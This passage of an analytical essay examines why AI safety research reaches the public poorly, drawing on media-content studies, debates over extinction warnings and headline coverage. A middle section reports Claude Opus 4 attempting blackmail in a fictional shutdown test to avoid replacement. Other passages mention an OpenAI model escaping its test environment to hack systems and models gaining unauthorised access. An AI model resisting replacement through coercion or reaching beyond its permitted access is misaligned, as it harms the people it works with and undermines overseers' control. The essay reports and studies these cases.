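That is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which a frightening story about the future makes readers stop caring about biased hiring software. But the experiment compared people who read extinction headlines with people who read nothing. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace a story about hiring software that would have alarmed readers. The participants also read the headlines only once, whereas critics are complaining about years of coverage.

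Kayser-Bril's argument is mainly about politicians. Parliaments have limited time, so hours spent on superintelligence are unavailable for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also distinguishes between effects on individuals and on institutions. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Testing that would take a different kind of study, such as one that tracked how much committee time went to present harms before and after a wave of warnings.

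Lennard's own example gives some reason to doubt that the public is easily distracted. She finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. That opposition may have been a motive for changing the subject, but it had grown despite more than three years of extinction warnings from executives, politicians and activists.

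### Whether the speakers mean it

Kayser-Bril accuses the industry of duplicity, and his best evidence is a March 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models. Musk and other executives signed it, and according to Kayser-Bril, none of them observed the moratorium. That looks bad, but someone can sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour describes a version of this reasoning, in which worse people will build the technology if conscientious people don't. Seymour regards the warnings as "criti-hype", a term from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". But he accepts that Coxon and a colleague at Anthropic who supported him believe what they say. The reasoning is very convenient for people who want to build AI, but they may still believe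 it.

Many warnings also predate the AI companies or came from people who weren't selling AI. Ball himself cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking's repeated prophecies, and a 2025 book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasting that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, the companies took up fears that already existed.

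A company can still use an inherited fear to sell its products, and Altman's record shows how hard it is to tell whether this is happening. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In late 2023, when OpenAI was already famous, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 blog post about the future of AI did not mention extinction. Two years later he joined the calls for a slowdown. He may have changed his mind as the technology changed, or he may say whatever suits the moment. But the sequence is evidence against the simple explanation that he used fear to sell a product, because for a while he talked about extinction less as he had more to sell.

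A warning is better evidence of sincerity when it hurts the speaker's own interests. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company on the risk that its stance on safety could bring heightened scrutiny and disproportionate regulation. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) relays Axios' reading that Anthropic meant the Trump administration, although it named nobody.

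Anthropic's safety stance had already done it some harm. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company was still fighting the designation in court when it published the prospectus, and it told investors that customers might delay or decide against purchases.

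This is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic got into trouble with the Pentagon for refusing to permit certain uses of its AI, which is little evidence of whether Amodei believes his own estimate that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity. And American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), so their lawyers have good reason to list everything.

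The length of Anthropic's risk factors mainly reflects thorough legal work. They run to 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX. But *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) includes a chart showing that Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used about 50,000 words for its own risk factors, not far short of Anthropic's 70,000.

The critics' claim that the warnings are insincere is their hardest to prove, and their case doesn't depend on it. In a discussion that Axios quoted, former technology executive Steve Dowling attributed the warnings to fundraising, self-justification, audience engagement and a little ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives attribute them to genuine concern. The same person can have all of these motives.

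### Safety-washing and the spread of suspicion

Companies can also mislead in the opposite direction through safety-washing, which means presenting themselves or their products as safer than their practices warrant. Safety-washing complements warnings about the technology's dangers, which give customers a reason to buy from a company that appears careful.

Someone arguing that safety warnings work as marketing could point to Anthropic's prospectus. In a letter to investors, the founders described the company as values-driven and said they had started it largely so that the world could gain from AI and "avoid its dangers". Ortutay notes that the company presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. Mills reports that Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that its models might improve "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures,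 and disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

The letter alone gives a rosier picture than the rest of the prospectus supports. If Anthropic used the letter's language in its advertising without the rest, the charge of safety-washing would be strong. But the company published both, so the charge depends on its conduct, particularly whether it holds back a profitable model when the safety work isn't finished.

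Suspicion of safety-washing leads people to discount good test results, and suspicion of hype leads them to discount bad ones. Someone who holds both suspicions firmly enough will dismiss either result, and so can learn nothing from any test a company publishes.

Some critics come close to this. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, describes the researchers behind the September warnings as young men who got a bad feeling because their company's hacking software did what it was programmed to do, though he accepts that automated hacking has become more frightening. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, groups stories of "rogue" AI agents with predictions of civilisational disaster, as claims that generate press and impress investors. But whether a model broke into a particular computer in July can be checked against server logs,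 with help from the computer's owner, whereas nobody can check today whether AI will kill everyone in the 2030s.

The effect on someone like Denise can be put in numbers, all of them invented. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model deceives its testers, and then the company announces that it does. If she believes that the company would announce this 90% of the time when it was true and only 5% of the time when it was false, she should now be 89% sure:

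(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

If she thinks the company likes the publicity and would make the announcement 60% of the time even when it was false, the 0.05 becomes 0.60 and her confidence reaches only 39%. That is reasonable given what she believes about the company. But she would be making a mistake if she applied the same discount to a university team that reported the same result and had no product to sell, because they were all "AI people". She could then give almost no credit to a sound finding from people with little to gain.

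The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks predictions of extinction by 2030 are absurd, but Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against people who had belittled his experience. He pointed out that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. A few days later, Bode emphasised that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. Marcus thought that some of what Coxon said was true, some was speculative and some was outside his expertise, and that the media too rarely told them apart.

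## The case that the research itself is hard to convey

A third explanation is that AI safety research is obscure mainly because of its subject and its audience. The worst dangers are frightening and unlike anything people have lived through, and the findings often depend on conditions that take several paragraphs to explain. Even someone who reads a careful article about a safety finding and trusts the people behind it could come away with the wrong idea.

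*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about warnings of extinction. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public involved in AI policy. They argue that three features of human psychology kept three years of prominent warnings from producing a mass movement for regulation.

### Three psychological barriers

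People avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone may therefore play the message down or stop listening.

People also underestimate exponential growth, and many warnings assume that AI will speed up its own development. In an invented example, an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every six months. After five years it can do tasks that take 1,024 hours, about half a working year. Someone who expected the length to grow by one hour every six months would predict 11 hours, and would probably find the correct forecast absurd.

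The last barrier is the lack of a personal reference point. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. A pharmacist can easily picture a chatbot giving a customer the wrong dose, but an AI takeover is harder to relate to because nobody has experienced one.

The psychology behind all three barriers comes from other fields, including research on cancer care and advertising. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experiments showing that the barriers operate when the subject is AI.

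The evidence they have about AI best fits the last barrier. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when AI leaders signed a statement about extinction in May 2023, but they stayed low overall, and that November's international summit at Bletchley Park barely changed them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Parents can imagine losing a child, which may explain the response. But people also search for whatever is in the news, so agenda-setting could explain the same pattern.

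There is less reason to think that people avoid thinking about extinction. Extinction headlines shifted opinions in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, although an experiment can't show who would otherwise have skipped the story. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put it among their top two issues. Most of those who expect extinction have evidently thought about it and given priority to other issues.

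Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* lists the reasons Americans gave for rejecting the 2023 statement. About 23% of these respondents didn't believe AI would cause extinction. Others thought AI was not a threat yet or that other dangers were more pressing. These are ordinary grounds for disagreement and don't suggest that people were avoiding the subject, though people may not notice when they do so.

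Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted nuclear war and still influenced public opinion. They reply that its audience had seen photographs of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This defends the self-reference effect well, but it suggests that people can face mass death on screen when they have something to compare it with, so fear of death alone would not be much of a barrier.

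The barriers apply to only a small part of the research. In the LessWrong count, few safety papers were about deception or dangerous capabilities. A study of sycophancy involves no deaths or exponential growth, and anyone who has used a chatbot can compare its findings with their own experience. If Denise hasn't heard of that work either, the barriers can't be the reason.

### What people think AI is

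One possibility is that people have no suitable picture of AI to fit a safety finding into. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The participants came from an opt-in panel but closely matched the population on age, sex, education and ethnicity. The researchers sorted most of the answers into 20 groups, including these:

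| AI is like a... | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Falling |
| Assistant | 8% | Rising |
| Robot | 8% | Rising |
| Computer | 7% | Falling |
| Child | 4% | Rising |
| Teacher | 3% | Rising |
| Friend | 2% | Rising |
| Animal | 2% | No clear change |

Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%. The metaphors' scores, based on the words people used, rose by 41% for warmth and fell by 8% for competence.

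Picturing AI as a calculator or a friend doesn't help people much in understanding a safety finding. If the finding is that a model deceived someone, a person who pictures a calculator may assume that an engineer programmed the deception, since calculators don't deceive anyone, and a person who pictures a friend may hear a story about betrayal. Alignment researchers would say that developers train a model by rewarding some kinds of output and can't fully predict what else it will learn to do. One participant came close to this description by comparing AI to a dog that learns tricks for rewards, and another compared it to a tame wolf. But comparisons to children, animals and other living things made up only about 7% of the answers.

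These answers are limited evidence about safety stories. The question was how AI works, not how it might go wrong, and someone who types "a calculator" may be able to say much more in conversation. The survey also ended before AI agents became common.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) found similar divisions in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and in 57 interviews with AI professionals. People disagreed about whether developers write an AI system's abilities or the abilities emerge from large-scale training, whether the system is a passive tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development. Anthis and colleagues warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people default to familiar ones.

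To understand a finding about deception, readers need to grasp both that the developers made the model but didn't write the behaviour, and that the model can act on a goal without having human feelings. The interviewees worked in AI, though, so the study can't show how often people outside the field have trouble with these points. In the Rethink Priorities survey, only about 5% of those who rejected the extinction statement argued that AI couldn't do harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough.

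Science fiction gives people a ready-made picture of dangerous AI. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one expert said that vivid thought experiments in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark made disasters from superhuman AI very easy to talk about, but that this didn't make them the greatest risk. If so, the extinction story is one of the easiest parts of the subject to convey, and the research is the part that doesn't reach people.

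### How a test became "AI blackmails user"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. In one test it describes, researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

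The researchers built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. In one version, the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's values. The model still attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, and the rate was higher when the emails implied the new system had different values.

When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. Anthropic concluded that such extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models, and that they didn't seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary use. The 84% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often Claude would blackmail someone in a real office. The result was still worrying, because developers want a model to behave well even when it has no good way to achieve its goal.

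The headlines included:

- BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*
- Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025)
- The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*
- IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*

Only the last headline mentions a test. Someone who saw the Decoder headline would reasonably think that a real engineer had received a threat. The BBC kept one condition, the planned removal, but its wording suggests that the system makes threats whenever anyone tells it that it will be removed.

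The articles gave more context than their headlines. The BBC's first sentence mentioned testing, and the summary under the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) called the test fictional. A month later, *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025), from the news agency AFP, reported near the top that Claude had "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer", but explained only several paragraphs later that such behaviour appeared when researchers put models through extreme scenarios.

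Lack of space can't explain all the omissions. Nolan's full headline had 14 words, and so did the IBTimes UK headline, which mentioned the test. A 13-word headline could even have included the lack of alternatives: "AI often chose blackmail in a test that left it one other option". Editors therefore chose to leave out much of what was lost, which counts against the idea that the research is inherently hard to convey. But the instruction about goals, the exact version behind the 84% figure and Anthropic's judgement about ordinary use don't fit in any headline, and many people read only the headline.

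Readers might wrongly believe that Claude blackmailed a real person, or they might learn later that researchers had staged the scenario and wrongly dismiss it as a stunt. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2025) praised Anthropic for its openness about such results but saw little use in headlines that make people wonder whether their chatbot is plotting against them. She also worried that the backlash would lead other companies to disclose less.

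A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model could act by itself with tools. In this unfamiliar situation, the model apparently treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story would. It had probably learned how such an AI behaves from science fiction.

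The researchers then found ways to reduce the behaviour. They trained one experimental model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Training on conversations in which Claude advises people about ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in tests of this kind to about zero, even though the conversations looked nothing like the tests.

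Headline writers emphasized the science-fiction side of the story more than the research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) mentioned the remedy in the summary below the headline, but not in the headline itself. Siddell's *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* (2026), on the GB News website, called the fictional executive a "human user", which could mean anyone who uses a chatbot. Someone who read only the headlines for a year would have seen twice that Claude blackmails people without learning that alignment researchers had found a way to mostly stop it.

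### Whether to lead with extinction

People who want the public to take AI risk seriously disagree about what to tell it first. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for bluntness. He says listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and will treat extinction as a fringe worry if the speaker does. He also thinks modest proposals arouse suspicion, because people wonder why a bill like California's SB 1047 would ask companies for little more than annual safety reports if AI might kill everyone.

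Soares's evidence is mostly anecdotal. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement, but most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Soares concedes that the fate of SB 1047 doesn't settle the argument either. A friend who helped write the bill thought it was slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it was too timid.

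Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with harms that people already recognise. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

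This is better evidence than a list of endorsements, but a forced ranking shows only which messages people prefer, so the last-placed theme could still persuade many of them. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme, and one badly received message pulled down the average for mental health. The researchers did not observe whether anyone signed anything. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, which is a poor basis for a political movement.

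Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to independent audits and testing before release, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that the anger might lead only to age limits.

Focus groups from summer 2026 suggest that concern about AI's present harms doesn't automatically lead to concern about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe. In the first round, it cited warnings from AI executives, which failed to convince conservatives. In the second, it described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and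 hacked other systems. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer struck them as fearmongering.

That favours a compromise in which a speaker starts with familiar harms and uses a real event to make the larger danger believable. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and openly admitted that the risks sound like Hollywood. The incident probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much.

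All these communicators want people to worry or to support regulation, and none of Trippenbach's six themes was the research itself. A message about extinction might frighten Denise, and one about jobs might get her to sign a petition, but she wouldn't necessarily learn from either that anyone tests models for deception.

### Books, video and podcasts

A book or a long interview has room for the conditions that a headline leaves out, but it is hard to reach people who don't already follow the subject. In March 2026 Soares spoke about his book at Harvard. He gave a 13-minute talk, followed by a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and the event also included questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after, and 89 of the about 180 people who came completed both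 surveys.

The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or a similar disaster rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the arguments beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. This is some evidence for Soares's blunt approach and against the view that people recoil from talk of extinction. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, the speaker co-wrote the study, and nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted.

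The event mostly reached people who already knew about the topic. Of the 89 people, 73 said they had previously heard at least a moderate amount about it. Some 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates.

Books and podcasts can still matter if the few people they reach are influential. Soares mentions that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, an online scenario about runaway AI progress, and that Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. Both men were thinking about the danger, but Cruz's question came more from films than from anything evaluators have measured.

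Film has a much larger audience, and Trippenbach and colleagues credit documentaries such as *An Inconvenient Truth*, about climate change, and *Blackfish*, about captive killer whales, with moving their subjects up the public agenda. For AI, the films people remember are fiction. When Engagious told its second-round groups about the OpenAI incident, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps partly because the script had mentioned Hollywood. These stories helped them imagine a machine out of control, but most of them don't show safety testing.

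## What content analyses of AI news have counted

If newsrooms follow the companies, counts of the people quoted in AI news should show it. Researchers have made several such counts since 2018, and most found that people from industry got more space than any other group of sources. The size of the lead varies a great deal, partly because the researchers used different counting rules. The counts covered AI news in general, and reporters may turn to different people for stories about AI safety.

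### Whom reporters quote

The British figures from 2018 that Nielsen later cited come from Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream outlets. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and universities 17%.

A follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, suggests that even the 17% was not very independent. It searched 114 major news outlets from 1980 to September 2019 for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% of these academics with ties to industry received 64.8% of the news mentions but had only 18.3% of the academic citations, so their scholarly standing doesn't explain the attention. More than half of the 300 had never appeared in the news.

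The ties may not have caused the coverage. Technology companies were hiring prominent academics at the time, so some academics may have been famous before they joined a company. One British journalist told the researchers that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind".

Both studies are now history, since even the second ends three years before ChatGPT came out.

A more recent American count, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. In those articles, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, and 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society groups.

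Barakat also looked at how the newspaper introduced people. It called industry sources "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". It tended to present people from outside the industry as sceptics, regardless of what they had said. One article named the insiders but referred to their critics only as "civil society groups and academics". A university researcher who had measured how often a model deceives its users would fit badly into the role of sceptic, because the measurement would come across as one side of an argument.

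The figures cover only three months at one newspaper, and Barakat's article doesn't give the number of stories in the sample. Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm that wants reporters to use a wider range of sources. The labels are examples Barakat picked, so they don't show how often the Times treated outsiders this way.

*Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* (Tuasikal, 2024) reports a fuller count from Indonesia. Tuasikal collected 777 articles that five news sites published between January and June 2024 and sorted their 1,025 sources by hand. Business supplied 55.6% of the sources, government 16.4%, academics 13.1% and advocacy groups 4.2%. About 60% of the articles had only one source, usually from business. Two of the sites printed the same quotation from a bank about its new chatbot under different headlines, which suggests that both had copied a press release.

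The average doesn't show how much the sites differed. At Liputan6.com, which published two-fifths of the articles, business supplied 67% of the sources. At tvOneNews.com, government sources slightly outnumbered business sources, and the site quoted no academics in six months. At Kompas.com, academics made up 25% of the sources, but they appeared as authors of opinion pieces, and one law professor wrote 11 of the site's 18 such pieces.

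### How the rule changes the result

Tuasikal also cites an older American finding that newspapers used business sources 64.7% of the time, scientists 29.1% and other experts 23.6%. These figures total more than 100%, so they are probably shares of articles, which can quote several kinds of people. The Indonesian figures are shares of sources. A newspaper that quoted one executive and three professors in every story would have a business share of 100% if counted by article and 25% if counted by source.

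In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) counted the same coverage in two ways, which shows how much the counting rule matters. They took one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, from November 2020 to November 2022. Eleven trained coders read the articles for interpretations of AI, such as that it will destroy jobs or that it helps doctors, and recorded who voiced each one. This left 1,588 articles with at least one interpretation.

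By this rule, journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations. Economic actors, mostly companies, supplied 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Zai and colleagues then used software to identify the people and organisations that were the subjects of sentences in the same coverage. Politicians' share rose to 32.8%, scientists' to 20.8% and economic actors' to 18.6%, while journalists' fell to 14.6%. The software would have counted a president who visited a chip factory, even if the president expressed no opinion about AI.

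When journalists are excluded, as they are in most other studies, companies supplied about 36% of the interpretations in the manual count, close to the 33% in the British study. These results are therefore weaker evidence against the view that companies dominate the news than they seem. The main difference from the British study is that scientists supplied a much larger share, about 31%. Zai and colleagues rejected their hypothesis that economic actors would speak far more than scientists.

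| Study | Outlets and dates | What the researchers counted | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, eight months, 2018 study | Sources | 33% |
| Zai and colleagues, by hand | Eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–22 | Speakers who interpreted AI | 13%, or 36% without journalists |
| Zai and colleagues, by software | The same eight newspapers | Named subjects of sentences | 19% |
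| Barakat | New York Times, January–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% |
| Tuasikal | Five Indonesian sites, January–June 2024 | Sources quoted or referred to | 56% |

The table can't show a trend, because no two of the studies used the same outlets and the same rule in different years. The share may have risen from about a third before ChatGPT to well over half afterwards, since the companies became much bigger news.

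The large share for journalists also matters because a reporter who quotes only executives may still tell readers how to judge them. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined how an article's sources relate to its tone. They coded all 208 articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022 that mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph. Three-quarters of the articles cited someone from business.

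The articles were most favourable when everyone they cited had a stake in the AI product they discussed. Of these 52 articles, 71% mainly stressed benefits. The share fell to 46% when the reporter also cited other people, and to 12% when the reporter cited nobody with a stake. Part of this difference must come from the choice of story, since an article about a new product will naturally cite its maker and an article about a scandal may not. Reporters could still be critical when they cited only people with a stake. Of such articles, 38% in the New York Times mainly stressed costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

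Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as having a stake if they had developed the tool being reported on. A similar rule would be useful for safety news, because an evaluator who reports an alarming test result is independent of the company but has a stake in the test. Readers would benefit most from hearing from someone who neither built the model nor ran the test, and a count that only separates companies from universities would not show whether the coverage included such a person.

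### Which companies get the attention

Articles can focus on companies without quoting them. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) covers 12,000 articles from 2025, in 500 leading outlets across 37 markets. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. ChatGPT appeared in 36% of all the articles and Claude in 4%. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman received 33% of the attention, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%.

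Carma sells media monitoring, and its article ends by inviting readers to consult the firm. The article doesn't explain how Carma chose the 12,000 stories or decided which companies they were about. But the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is so large that other reasonable rules probably wouldn't remove it. Anthropic's share has very likely grown since, because its dispute with the Pentagon and its stock market listing both came in 2026.

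These figures fit the idea that reporters follow companies, but not that they follow the safety research within them. OpenAI had only about one and a half times as many safety papers as Anthropic in the LessWrong analysis, but more than five times as much coverage in Carma's count. News coverage in 2025 probably followed the number of people who used a product much more closely than the amount of safety research behind it.

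The figures also fit poorly with the argument that safety warnings are good publicity. Anthropic presented itself as the careful company throughout 2025 and got a small share of the coverage. Carma adds that this position didn't make the company's coverage much more favourable than that of its rivals. Warnings could still have helped with investors or recruits, who don't depend on newspapers to hear about a company.

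Carma also compared the reasons for trusting AI that appeared in the news with those the public gave. Articles about trust most often mentioned accuracy, then transparency, then human oversight. The public's first choice was safety and the prevention of misuse, which was not among the top three in the news. This suggests that newsrooms may have been missing an audience for stories about safety, although a survey answer about trust is weak evidence that people want to read about alignment research.

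### Which dangers make the news

A large share of AI news describes harm. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out articles that described any effect of AI, then summarise each harmful effect, then put each summary into one category. The model found harms in 16,312 articles.

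About half of these articles (50.6%) mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and political deception. About a third (32.9%) mentioned legal risks and threats to people's rights, mainly through privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risk, which here included humans losing control of AI and AI working against human interests, appeared in 7.2% of these articles, or under 3% of all the AI articles in the sample.

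The 7.2% is approximate. Two people who categorised 1,060 of the summaries agreed almost perfectly with each other but much less with the model. Its average score was 0.60, on a measure where 1 means that it found every item in a category and put nothing there by mistake. The researchers therefore dropped six of their twelve categories and kept those in which the model had found at least 70% of the items that belonged there. One of the dropped categories covered faults in AI systems, including safety risks, so the results leave out the category closest to much safety research.

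A second study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), fills that gap. It used the same news database and period, but covered only six countries and used a different set of categories, taken from an MIT repository of AI risks. One category, "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", appeared in 20% of the American articles that described harms, behind economic and environmental harms at 37% and malicious use at 31%.

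This time the sorting was accurate: in a test on 300 summaries, the model agreed with the human coders on every item in the safety category. But the category covers very different topics. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about flaws in products, such as ChatGPT guardrails that "can be easily broken", while right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI that might wipe out humanity. Both topics count equally towards the 20%, and an article could qualify without mentioning any testing.

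Allaham and colleagues remark that safety was not among the leading categories despite the prominence of research on dangerous capabilities, but they didn't measure how prominent that research was. The two studies also draw on largely the same material, so they can't confirm each other. The researchers could download only 26% of the articles selected for the first study and 18% for the second, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. Several newspapers with paywalls have specialist technology reporters, so the studies may have missed some of the best coverage of the research.

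Even so, they suggest a reason, other than favouring companies, why safety research gets little coverage. News about AI's harms mainly covers jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination, while few safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count mentioned direct harms to society. Reporters covering the harms their readers care about most will therefore seldom need to call interpretability researchers.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that danger became a more common theme. The researchers used software that recognises types of situation from the words used to describe them, and selected the types that involve danger, including deception, weapons and crime. The share of AI articles containing at least one of these types rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% after. References to "AI risks" with no explanation of what the risks were also became more frequent.

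That rise is real but hard to interpret. The software treated "safe" as a danger word along with "risk" and "harm", so it would count an article about a new safeguard the same way as one about a disaster. Only about 48% of the passages it classed as risky situations mentioned AI as part of the situation.

Fear of losing control of AI was also in the news well before ChatGPT. Anthis and colleagues cite an analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage that found that both this fear and hopes for AI in healthcare had grown.

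### Caution without researchers

Vicsek and colleagues found little hype in the three American newspapers, although critics often say that AI journalism repeats the industry's hype. More of the articles stressed benefits than costs (46% against 37%), but few made grand promises. Disappointment was more common than hype, and over half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. Nine in ten were mainly about the present, and only a few raised the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

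The study covers the year before ChatGPT, when interest in AI had dipped, so it doesn't cover the boom that followed. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research that extends into the boom. João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen studied coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. They found more tension and uncertainty than simple enthusiasm, and all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

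Magalhães still thinks the newspapers served the interests of large technology companies, because they presented AI as inevitable and so left readers to debate its direction but not whether it had to come. This is an interpretation of how the articles were written, which percentages can't confirm or refute. It does show that critical coverage can still centre on the companies.

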